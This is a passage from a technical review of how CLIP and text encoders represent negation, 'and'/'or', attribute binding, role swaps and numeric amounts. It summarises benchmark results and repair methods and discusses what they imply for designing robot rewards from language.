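As another control, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article at a random place in a sentence. With FastText, an older method, the article moved the vector more than "not" did. With a BERT model trained on Dutch and tested on short Dutch phrases, "not" moved the vector more, and the distributions of similarity scores for the two insertions overlapped by only about 2%.

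### Negated captions in CLIP

A CLIP reward depends on how a sentence vector ranks pictures, so similarity between sentences is only indirect evidence about it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, the encoder must find a picture from a caption that also mentions something absent, such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it must choose among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny.

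Adding a negated phrase to captions for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, lowered CLIP's recall by 6.8 percentage points. Recall here is the share of captions whose picture appears in the top five results. The loss was modest because the rest of the caption still identifies the picture. Losses were larger on generated pictures that came in pairs, one with an object and one without. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP tuned for word order and similar distinctions, lost 23 points on these pairs, and CoN-CLIP, tuned specifically for negation, lost 18. Larger versions of CLIP were not reliably better.

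The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret. The first version of the paper reported a score of 15% for CLIP on COCO, well below the 25% expected from guessing, but later papers measured 39% for the same model. Encoders can also gain points by favouring one sentence pattern. CoN-CLIP did best on questions whose answer had the form "includes X but not Y" and got every question with an affirmative answer wrong, at least when the captions followed fixed templates.

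*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the rest of the caption and ranked COCO photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for each kind of object X. CLIP detected the object well with "a X" (AUC 0.88). But the two rankings correlated at 0.94, so "no" hardly changed the order. For "no X", a correct encoder should usually score a photograph without the object above one with it. The table shows how often each encoder did.

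| Scoring method | Photograph without X scores higher for "no X" |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% |
| CoN-CLIP | 17.2% |
| CLIP tuned on NegBench's training captions | 12.7% |
| NegCLIP tuned on NegBench's training captions | 10.9% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% |
| CLIP's score for X, reversed outside the encoder | 88.7% |

All the encoders, including the four tuned on negated captions, scored well below the 50% expected by chance. A robot rewarded for similarity to "no cup" would usually get more reward by keeping a cup in view.

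### Why scores average the concepts

To explain these results, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector t of a compound sentence, such as "a cat and a dog", into two parts:

t = αt_A + ωt_B + t⊥

Here t_A and t_B are the vectors of "a cat" and "a dog". The first two terms are the closest match to t that any weighted sum of these vectors can give, called the span part. The remainder t⊥ is perpendicular to both. If "and", "or" or "neither" does anything that a weighted sum cannot do, its effect has to come from the remainder. Taking the dot product with a picture's vector v gives

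t·v = αs_A + ωs_B + t⊥·v

where s_A and s_B are the picture's scores for "a cat" and "a dog". The weights α and ω turned out nearly equal for "and", "or" and "neither". When the remainder has little effect, the score therefore ranks pictures by the average of s_A and s_B.

"And" calls for the minimum of the two concepts' scores. An average is a poor substitute because a high score for one concept can make up for a low score for the other, as when the clumsy lift's total was higher than an acceptable lift's. In CLIP, scores for "A and B" correlated more strongly with the average (0.82) than with the minimum (0.74). Pictures containing both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of object pairs.

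For "or", the average moves the reward in the right direction but makes it too high when both conditions hold. If a robot needs to press only one of two buttons, it should get the same reward for pressing one as for pressing both, but adding the scores gives a higher reward for pressing both. For "neither A nor B", the average moves the reward in the wrong direction. Pictures with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair.

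Swapping "and" for "or" changed CLIP's ranking about as little as a trivial rewording did. The old and new rankings had a correlation of about 0.94 after the swap and 0.95 after the rewording. Replacing one of the objects changed the ranking much more (the paper gives the correlation as both 0.47 and 0.64). Alshehri and colleagues call this a bag of concepts. It resembles bag-of-words behaviour, except that the logical words have almost no effect.

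### A "not" direction that is too weak

How much the remainder can change depends on its share G of the variation in scores across pictures:

G = Var(t⊥·v) / (Var(t_span·v) + Var(t⊥·v))

If the two parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, the remainder reverses the order of a random pair of pictures with probability ½ − arcsin(√(1 − G))/π, which is about 10% at G = 0.1. The parts are only approximately independent, since their correlation averaged 0.31 in absolute value.

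Alshehri and colleagues also ranked pictures by the remainder alone. For "not A", the remainder ranked 68% of pairs correctly, so it contains information about negation. Multiplying it by increasing factors raised the accuracy of the whole vector from 12% to about 66%. Scaling failed for "neither A nor B", whose remainder ranked only 17% of pairs correctly. That remainder scored pictures with both objects highest and pictures with neither lowest, as if it measured how prominent the objects were.

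They then subtracted the vector of "X" from that of "not X". The difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.62 across objects, so CLIP has a fairly consistent "not" direction. But the difference is only 0.31 long, so the cosine between "X" and "not X" is about 0.95. On average, adding the difference to "X" lowers the score of pictures with the object by 0.017 and raises the score of those without it by 0.008, which narrows the gap between them by 0.025. If "X" scores pictures with the object 0.06 higher than the rest, which is plausible, "not X" still scores them 0.035 higher. The difference would have to be more than twice as long to reverse the order.

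The consistency is also a drawback, because adding one fixed "not" vector to every sentence would change each picture's score by the same amount whether the sentence excluded dogs or cats. It could not lower the scores of dog pictures for one sentence and cat pictures for the other. Only the remainder, the part of the difference that varies with the object, can do that. As evidence, Alshehri and colleagues found that the remainder for "not a dog" was useless for "not a cat", and that swapping remainders between objects reduced ranking accuracy from 65% to 51%.

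### Is it the data, the encoder or the dot product?

The simplest explanation is that CLIP saw few examples of negation in training. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of CLIP's training captions contained negation. The captions in a training batch are also mostly about different things. A batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so CLIP can usually match a caption to its image by the nouns alone. In Alhamoud and colleagues' supplement, LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder but a large language model for text, did much better than CLIP, which suggests that the weakness is in how CLIP processes text.

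However, tuning on more examples has not been enough. In the published version of NegBench, tuning on its millions of synthetic captions improved multiple-choice accuracy by 28 points, yet the tuned models score only 11–13% for "no X" in the table above. Both results can hold because choosing between two captions for one picture depends on the difference between the caption vectors, while ranking pictures for one caption depends on the whole vector, including the part that names the unwanted object. Tuning can correct the difference without changing that larger part. A designer who rewards "no X" minus "X" could therefore benefit from a tuned encoder that would be useless with "no X" alone.

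Tuning can also have side effects. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found that CoN-CLIP returned irrelevant pictures for negated queries. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that models tuned to deny objects that are present can do worse than plain CLIP at denying objects that are absent, and vice versa.

Sammani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the internal vectors of CLIP's text encoder to tell captions from their negations, and it was at least 99% accurate by the fourth layer. But a probe can do this by detecting the word "no", even if the vectors don't encode what the word applies to. Encoders that match text with sound encode this only weakly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that moving the negation from one sound to another changed the sentence vector less than replacing a sound did.

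*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the geometry is the problem, because no set of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent both basic image content and negation. Its conditions require the vector for "not x" to be −t(x), the opposite of the vector for x. They also require the vectors for two negated concepts to be more similar than the vectors for the concepts themselves, since "not a dog" and "not a cat" both fit most pictures. But the dot product of −a and −b equals that of a and b, so the two requirements contradict each other. A CLIP reward only compares sentences with pictures, so it does not need the second requirement. Without it, −t(x) is a good vector for "not x".

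*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that no single vector can score every picture without a cat above every picture with one by a fixed margin. The proof rules out only a positive threshold between the two groups, but the threshold can be zero or negative. If cat pictures have the vector (1, 0, 0) and all other pictures have 0 as their first entry, the sentence vector (−1, 0, 0) scores cat pictures at −1 and all others at 0.

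For a single negated concept, the problem lies in the text encoder rather than the dot product. The encoder produces the wrong vector, and its training did little to encourage a better one. The geometric objection holds for "and" and "or", because adding graded scores cannot reproduce a minimum or a maximum.

### Three repairs without retraining

Sammani and colleagues use their probe to steer CLIP. The probe supplies a direction w, learned from 4,000 captions and their negations. When a query contains a negation, they blend this direction into the internal vector h at every layer of the text encoder:

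h ← (1 − α)h + α|h|w

Later layers then process the changed vector, so they could in principle combine the negation with the concept, which a fixed addition to the final embedding cannot do. The test searched 25,000 photographs using 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A vision-language model judged whether the top result showed the right scene without the unwanted object. Steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same as tuning on 12 million captions (53.1%). With a smaller judge model, tuning scored 55.9% and steering 53.7%.

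SpaceVLM treats "a dog but not a cat" as a region: the pictures within a certain angle of the vector for "dog" but outside the same angle around "cat". However, it scores pictures by their similarity to the direction through the region's centre, which is again a single vector:

d = [sin(a + θ/2) e_dog − sin(a − θ/2) e_cat] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors and a is the angle that bounds the region. If the sentences have a cosine of 0.8 and the boundary is at a cosine of 0.9, then d = 1.16 e_dog − 0.21 e_cat, a difference vector that subtracts only a little of e_cat. Moving the boundary to 0.95, still within the recommended range, reduces the weight on e_cat to almost zero.

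On COCO, SpaceVLM raised CLIP's recall on negated captions from 47.9% to 55.1%. The original captions, without the negated phrase, scored 54.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the unwanted concept out of the query, and deleting the negated phrase might work about as well.

Factored scoring, the method of Alshehri and colleagues, keeps the logic out of the vector. A language model first splits the sentence into concepts and notes which ones it negates. CLIP scores each concept separately, and a formula turns each score s into a number between 0 and 1:

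p = 1 / (1 + exp(−30(s − 0.22)))

For a negated concept, the method uses 1 − p. It then combines the values with an average that leans towards the minimum for "and" and towards the maximum for "or". For example, "a dog but not a cat" might be scored against a picture with both animals, each scoring 0.26. Each p is then 0.77, so "not a cat" contributes 0.23. The method uses the harmonic mean for "and", which gives 0.35. If the cat scored only 0.18, "not a cat" would contribute 0.77 and the result would be 0.77.

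The 88.7% in the earlier table comes from using 1 − p for a single concept. This reverses the ranking given by p, so the figure measures only how well CLIP detects the object. The full method, LCSE, adds a correction to CLIP's ordinary score to preserve information about style and setting. For a single negated concept, "no X", the correction is −2(s_X − 0.22), so LCSE still ranks pictures by their dot product with one vector, which is the vector of "no X" minus twice the vector of "X".

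Scoring concepts separately helps more when there are two of them. Alshehri and colleagues built a benchmark in which an encoder chooses the correct caption for a photograph from two that usually name the same objects but differ in their logic.

| Correct caption depends on | CLIP | NegationCLIP | CLIP with LCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not A | 58.0% | 76.3% | 88.0% |
| Neither A nor B | 54.4% | 58.8% | 82.4% |
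| A but not B | 66.0% | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| A and B | 68.7% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| A or B | 42.0% | 62.7% | 90.7% |

The method needs CLIP to detect objects reliably. Its accuracy was 90.4% when CLIP detected every object in the sentence with an AUC above 0.90, and 76.0% when the AUC for at least one object was below 0.75. The threshold of 0.22 also matters when choosing between captions. Lowering it to 0.18 cut accuracy on simple negation from 88% to 58%. The threshold doesn't affect how pictures are ranked by one negated concept, because changing it shifts every score in the same way.

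### Reasons that name what to avoid

With both encoders frozen, the prompt "the arm does not touch the wall" is likely to reward images that resemble contact with the wall. The tests above mostly concern objects in photographs, and contact may be harder to detect than an object such as a cup. It is safer to score "the arm touches the wall" and subtract that score from the reward. The sign is then correct by construction, but the reward still fails if CLIP cannot distinguish contact from a near miss.

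*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, notes that a picture can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Similarly, a robot can avoid the wall by not moving, so a penalty for contact needs to be paired with a reward for the task. A negated request can also be satisfied by accident, because almost any picture of a cup satisfies "a cup that is not flying". If neither trajectory in a comparison touches the wall, the reason "does not touch the wall" cannot explain the preference, and training on it may attach the reason to some other feature.

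Larger models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such models with human annotators. All eight agreed less with the annotators when the question was negative, as in "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?". The strongest model's agreement score fell from 74.3 to 66.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A designer who uses one of these models as a reward for keeping the arm off the wall should therefore ask whether the arm touches the wall and reverse the answer in code.

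A trained trajectory encoder is less affected by this problem. It can learn to place trajectories that avoid the wall along the vector of "does not touch the wall", whatever that vector encodes, as ReCouPLe could with its negated paraphrases. The problem appears when the same data set contains reasons that favour contact, such as "touches the wall to steady itself".

"Avoids collisions" may not work better than "does not collide". Direct tests of "avoids" are hard to find, but related results suggest that removing the "not" doesn't help. Alshehri and colleagues compared ways of negating an object by how well the remainder alone ranked pictures. "Not a X" scored 0.65, "without a X" 0.59, "lacking a X" 0.55 and "no X" 0.53. "Lacking", like "avoids", is negative without a separate negative word, and it carried a weaker signal than "not". "Withhold" and "administer" are also opposites without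 a "not", and their sentences still had a cosine of 0.96. "Avoids collisions" also mentions collisions, so an encoder that averages concepts will move its vector towards them. Wording that describes only the desired state, such as "the arm moves through open space", at least does not mention the thing to avoid.

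## Does the vector record which object has which property?

"Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" contain the same words. An encoder that adds up one vector per word gives both phrases the same vector, because a sum does not depend on order. A robot rewarded for similarity to the first phrase would get the same reward for the second arrangement. Researchers call an encoder's treatment of a sentence as an unordered set of words or concepts bag-of-words behaviour. Such an encoder lacks attribute binding, the record of which object has which property. CLIP's scores barely respond to "and" and "or", and only slightly more to which colour goes with which shape.

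### Finding the right picture without word order

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested four vision-language models on more than 50,000 cases. Its benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), pairs each photograph with its correct caption and a rearranged one. If a photograph shows a crouched cat near an open door, for example, the rearranged caption mentions an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose the correct caption for 62% of the attribute cases, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

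The standard test of such models had not revealed the problem. In that test, a model searches thousands of photographs for the one that matches a caption. Most models lost little accuracy when Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption, or when they cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Few photographs in a collection show both a horse and grass, so those words usually identify the right one in any order. CLIP is trained on the same matching task at a larger scale, so its training does little to teach it which of the two is eating the other.

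To fix this, they made the training task harder by adding very similar photographs and captions with rearranged words to each training batch, so that treating a caption as a bag of words no longer sufficed. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised CLIP's scores from 63% to 71% on ARO's attribute tests, from 63% to 81% on its relation tests, and from 48% to 86% on recognising the correct word order of COCO captions.

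Part of this improvement may have nothing to do with the pictures. The benchmark turns "The boy is playing in the park" into "The park is playing in the boy", which anyone can reject without seeing the photograph. *SugarCrepe* (2023) therefore used a chatbot to write more natural wrong captions. But in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on captions, with no access to any image, still chose the correct SugarCrepe caption 78.8% of the time, against 72.9% for CLIP. On the two kinds of swap, the caption-only model scored 76.7% and 75.2%, so NegCLIP, which scores 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps, does no better there.

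This criticism weakens the claims of improvement more than it weakens the original finding. A shortcut can raise a score, but it doesn't explain why CLIP scored so low when the shortcut was available. Artificial scenes don't offer this shortcut, because a blue cube is as plausible as a red one.

### Reading the pairing from each vector alone

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh used three sets of such scenes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLEVR shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE show pairs of animals with unusual colours or textures. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's colour or texture depends on whether it stands on the left or right. A classifier could exploit that link, which PUG:SPARE removes.

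They first tested whether CLIP could choose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped. Then they trained linear probes on the image vectors and the text vectors separately. Each probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube or the sphere. The probes were tested on combinations of two objects that were missing from the training data. The last column of the table gives CLIP's accuracy in choosing captions after a repair described below.

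| Scenes | Caption choice, CLIP | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Caption choice, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A probe that could tell which two colours were in the scene, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time, so the 0.12 expected from blind guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders from scratch to represent only which colours occur. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders scored 0.66 for CLEVR images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's vectors clearly do better, though the margin for text is smaller than it appears from the table.

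The image vectors also record which object has which property fairly well in crowded scenes. In one experiment, researchers placed a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so that neither colour nor shape alone could identify it. A linear classifier detected whether the red sphere was present with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Using CLIP's own captions to distinguish the two cases worked no better than chance.

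An image encoder and a text encoder can both record which color goes with which shape and still fail to match that information. In a toy example, the first four entries of each vector record red, blue, cube and sphere. The image encoder records the pairing in the fifth entry, and the text encoder records it in the sixth.

| Input | Vector | Dot product with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | – |
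| "Red cube and blue sphere" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| "Blue cube and red sphere" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) | 4 |

A probe can read the fifth entry of the image vectors or the sixth entry of the text vectors without error, but the dot product multiplies each of them by zero. Subtracting one caption vector from the other doesn't help, because the difference (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) is perpendicular to every image vector. A matrix that moves the sixth entry of the text vectors to the fifth position would fix the problem, giving scores of 5 and 3.

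Koishigarina and colleagues used a matrix of this kind for the repair in the table. They left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by a matrix A, so the score became v·(At), where v is the image vector and t is the text vector. They started with the identity matrix, which leaves the text vectors unchanged, and trained A to score correct captions above swapped ones. If both captions had the same text vector, no matrix could have recovered which object has which property.

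The experiment also measured whether the image and text encoders use the same directions, which a designer using two frozen encoders needs to know. The probes that read an object's colour from image vectors had a cosine of only 0.20 (78 degrees) with the corresponding text probes in CLEVR, and 0.09 (85 degrees) in PUG:SPARE. After the repair, the cosines rose to 0.75 and 0.65. The low initial cosines matter because near-chance caption choice does not quite prove that a reward would fail. A model that always scored the same one of the two captions higher would be right 50% of the time, even if its scores for that caption ranked the pictures correctly.

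On photographs, the repair raised accuracy from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations, but only from 63% to 69% on its attributes. Without swapped captions in training, accuracy was 59% on relations and 64% on attributes, so the matrix has to be trained on examples of the distinction it is meant to restore. The repair also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects. A designer could easily train such a matrix on pictures of the robot's workspace, since neither encoder has to change.

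Naming only one object in the sentence does not avoid the problem. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong phrase "yellow cube" mentions a property of each object, while the correct phrase "yellow sphere" describes only one of them. Koishigarina and colleagues argue that the wrong phrase may therefore fit the whole picture better. This could explain why CLIP and SigLIP did worse than guessing on a test that uses such phrases. Kang and colleagues report scores of 20–22% for CLIP and 13% for SigLIP, where guessing would give 25%.

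### How CLIP combines objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for where CLIP stores the pairing of objects and properties. They estimated a component for every object, such as "red cube", by averaging the vectors of all scenes containing it. Adding the components of two objects accounted for 92% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors and 84% in its image vectors. Adding separate components for red, cube, blue and sphere, which treats the scene as a bag of concepts, accounted for 84% and 71%. The information about pairing is therefore in the difference between the two methods, which is 8 percentage points for text and 13 for images.

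Removing the separate concept components left the pairing almost intact. Probes still identified the objects in 99% of text vectors and 85% of image vectors, although they could hardly identify any single colour or shape. Removing the object components destroyed both kinds of information. Uselis and colleagues also found that probes could identify the objects in 60% of text vectors and 71% of image vectors from untrained encoders. Untrained encoders evidently preserve some of the pairing, so a successful probe is weak evidence that CLIP learned to pair properties with objects during training.

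CLIP also seems to lack a general rule for storing pairs. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its contents, then tested them on scenes whose objects had never occurred in training. The predicted vectors usually indicated the right colours and shapes, but for CLIP's image encoder they indicated the right objects less than 20% of the time. If the vector for "purple cylinder" cannot be worked out from other purple things and other cylinders, the two encoders have to learn each combination separately, and there is no particular reason for their vectors to match on a new one.

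This qualifies the success of the linear repair. Koishigarina and colleagues held out pairs of objects, so a red cube in the test had almost certainly appeared in training beside some other object, whereas Uselis and colleagues held out the red cube entirely. A designer should therefore include every object that matters when training the matrix and not expect it to handle new ones.

*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested encoding objects such as "red cube" and "blue sphere" separately and averaging their vectors to search for scenes of simple shapes. The single-object vectors worked very well individually, but with the averaged vectors, only 9.4% of searches had the right picture in the top ten, compared with 23.0% for CLIP's ordinary search.

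### Is binding impossible on a sphere?

Kang and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They extend their argument about negation to binding and spatial relations, which they say no set of unit vectors can represent alongside basic image content. If they are right, neither better training nor a matrix can help.

The argument about binding starts from pictures of two objects. A picture of a cube and a sphere should be similar to "cube" and "sphere" and dissimilar to everything else. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best, and find that it points along the sum of the two objects' vectors. Next, they consider a red cube. Its vector should stay close to that of a cube but move towards "red":

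i(red cube) = (1 − δ) i(cube) + p t(red)

Here i and t are image and text vectors, δ is a small number, and p is whatever keeps the length at 1. If red suits cubes and spheres equally well, p is the same for both. Adding a red cube and a blue sphere then gives

½ [(1 − δ)(i(cube) + i(sphere)) + p t(red) + q t(blue)]

where q plays the same role for blue as p does for red. A blue cube and a red sphere give exactly the same expression. Two different scenes have the same vector, and no score computed from that vector can tell them apart.

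The algebra is correct, but the requirements don't force anyone to accept its starting point. They are inequalities. For instance, a picture of a cube and a sphere has to be more similar to "cube" than to the name of any absent object. Many vectors satisfy this, and the proof keeps only the one that maximises a particular sum. Suppose instead that cube, sphere, red and blue each have their own entry and a fifth entry records the pairing:

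red cube and blue sphere: (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3)

blue cube and red sphere: (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.3)

After scaling to length 1, both scenes have a similarity of 0.62 to "cube" and to "sphere", and 0 to any other object that has its own separate entry. The cosine similarity between the two scenes is 0.93, and Kang and colleagues require only that it be below 1. Their other conditions on objects and attributes also hold if a single red cube is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) before scaling and the other single objects follow the same pattern. If each caption has the same vector as its scene, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped caption scores 0.93.

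They tested whether their result survives small disturbances by adding random noise to the vectors, and the similarity between the two scenes stayed near 1. But a similarity near 1 can still meet a condition that requires only less than 1. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a vector entry that an encoder has learned to use for the pairing.

The proof also assumes that redness moves every object's vector in the same way. Real encoders are less regular. Sonthalia and colleagues found that changing one concept often moves vectors in quite different directions in different contexts. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single direction for "redder", but it allows for binding. An encoder can have both, since in the example above redness always adds 0.5 to the same entry and only the small fifth entry depends on the combination.

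The argument about spatial relations has a similar gap. It compares three pictures. The first shares an object's location with the second and a spatial relation with the third. Once the part common to all three vectors is subtracted, the first picture's remainder should have a positive dot product with each of the other two. Kang and colleagues again solve for one optimal placement, in which the second and third remainders point in exactly opposite directions, so the two dot products cannot both be positive. Other placements do meet the stated requirement, such as remainders along (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

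The two lines of work conflict on binding. Kang and colleagues write that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot give them the missing properties, but Koishigarina and colleagues re-projected them and raised accuracy at choosing the correct caption from 50% to 94%. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, using cosine similarity throughout. With enough variety in training, these encoders recognised both the individual concepts and the objects they formed almost perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. They needed training on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more.

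The successful encoders appear to multiply concepts as well as add them. Let red be +1 and blue −1, and let cube be +1 and sphere −1. In both of our scenes the colours add up to 0, and so do the shapes. But multiplying colour by shape for each object and then adding gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the red cube and blue sphere, and −1 − 1 = −2 for the blue cube and red sphere. Kang and colleagues have shown only that an encoder cannot bind concepts if all it does is add them. That is a fair description of most of what CLIP does, but the limit does not apply to all unit vectors.

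Their experiments are a better reason for caution than their proof, at least about spatial relations. After tuning on about 20,000 artificial examples, CLIP scored 25.5% on a test of spatial words, where guessing gives 25%. A small network that scored the image vector and text vector together did no better. A network trained on the grid of similarities between every word and every image patch reached 62.6%. One failed training run doesn't prove that a single vector can't do the task, but the results suggest that keeping the words and patches separate makes the task much easier to learn.

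### Who pushes whom

ReCouPLe uses only a text encoder to process a reason such as "the red cube pushes the blue cube", so the mismatch between images and text doesn't arise. The encoder still has to give "the blue cube pushes the red cube" a vector that is different enough to be useful.

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that share almost all their words. In some pairs the two sentences mean the same thing and in others they don't, and Deng matched the two groups for word overlap. The cosine between the sentence vectors separated the groups with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.65 for most encoders, and 0.70 for the best of 19. Language models that read both sentences together contained a much clearer signal, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 for most recent ones. The smallest version of T5 reached only about 0.65 this way, while Flan-T5, a later model tuned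 to follow instructions, reached 0.95.

Deng concludes that sameness of meaning is something a model computes from a pair of sentences, not a property of their separate vectors. A linear probe on the two vectors joined end to end scored near chance, but this is weak evidence because such a probe can only score each sentence separately and add the scores. It cannot detect whether two sentences match, whatever their vectors contain. Probes that also received the products and differences of corresponding entries are a fairer test, and they reached at most 0.64. A small non-linear network trained on 49,000 pairs reached between 0.72 and 0.75. Some of the information is therefore present, but in a form that a designer with a few hundred reasons could not extract.

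Tuning the encoders on such pairs raised the AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93. But their rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and they became worse at detecting duplicate questions.

Swapping roles is a more specific test. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who did what, exchanges the doer and the recipient, and writes the sentence out again. An encoder passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Every encoder failed some cases, and larger models did no better than small ones. Role swaps were harder than negation and about as hard as antonyms. However, *Sentence Smith* (2025), which applied the same edits to English text alone, found that negation and antonyms confused encoders more often than role swaps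 did, so the ranking apparently depends on the set-up. Some of the altered sentences were odd in other ways, which probably made them easier to reject than sentences that only swap two cubes.

Michail and colleagues also found that accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the program had changed only one sentence in each. So a short reason is safer than a long explanation.

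Language models do respond to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far different models agree about which sentences are similar. The agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received the same words in scrambled order. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, so the models develop their sensitivity to order in later layers. Unlike swapping two cubes, though, scrambling turns a sentence into nonsense. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shared words cause errors in similarity at every layer, even after training aimed at improving the similarities.

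### How much of a sentence one vector holds

Attempts to turn a vector back into text suggest that it holds much more information. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early methods recovered only a bag of words. A newer method, vec2text, generates a candidate text, then repeatedly encodes it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) recounts that vec2text, in its best setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, including word order. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the main content of texts from several encoders without training a separate model for each.

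If the vectors were true bags of words, vec2text could recover a sentence exactly only when its words had one likely order. Vec2text is built on a language model, so it can pick "the horse eats the grass" as the likely order. A fairer test for reward design would use sentences that are equally plausible with the objects swapped, such as those about two cubes. Even if vec2text passed, that would not show that a dot-product reward can reliably tell such sentences apart. Vec2text can use a tiny difference between two vectors by repeatedly adjusting its guess, while a dot product gives that difference only a tiny weight.

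Many reasons stop making sense when they are reversed. A wall cannot guide a puck, so a bag of words would be enough to represent "guides puck past wall". For stacking, however, the vector has to record which cube is on top, because "the red cube is on the blue cube" and its reversal describe equally ordinary outcomes.

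## Do sentence vectors preserve amounts and comparisons?

A person who prefers one attempt to another often means that the preferred attempt has more of something. Of the 15 reasons that Hwang and colleagues wrote for Meta-World, only three are worded as comparisons: "pushes more decisively after making contact", "pushes puck closer to goal" and "makes contact with puck sooner". The other twelve still work as comparisons because the program tended to pick a reason on which the preferred segment did much better than the other. "Lifts puck cleanly" therefore means that the preferred segment lifted the puck better.

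A reward for such a reason must rank amounts. If the reason is "closer to goal", a puck that stops 2 cm from the goal should score higher than one that stops 5 cm away, and one that stops 10 cm away should score lowest. If both encoders are frozen, the image vectors must already contain this order, but a trained trajectory encoder can learn it.

### Written quantities

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 text encoders give phrases such as "5 meters" and "6 meters" more similar vectors when the amounts are closer. The phrases covered length, mass, volume and time, over ranges such as 0 to 10, 0 to 1,000 and −100 to 100. For each phrase, they ranked all the others by cosine similarity and by true distance. For "2 meters", for example, "2.5 meters" should rank ahead of "7 meters". They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation,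 which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Multiplied by 100, the correlation is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

The encoders averaged 36, which means they ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. Scores ranged from 25 to 50. Larger models had no clear advantage. Three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 38, 40 and 37. The much older all-mpnet-base came third, with 43.

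Spelling seems to explain many of the errors. In the two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". They then encoded 100 random numbers and compared the cosine for each pair with the number of characters or tokens that must change to turn one number into the other, and with the difference in value. In 19 of the 24 encoders, the cosines correlated more closely with spelling than with value. In Google's EmbeddingGemma, the correlation was 52 with spelling and 3 with value.

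The vectors might still contain the amounts in a form that cosine similarity weights badly. To check, Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe to predict the physical distance from the entry-by-entry absolute differences between two vectors. On held-out phrases, the probe raised the average score only from 33 to 36, and no encoder exceeded 52. They concluded that poor weighting is not the main problem.

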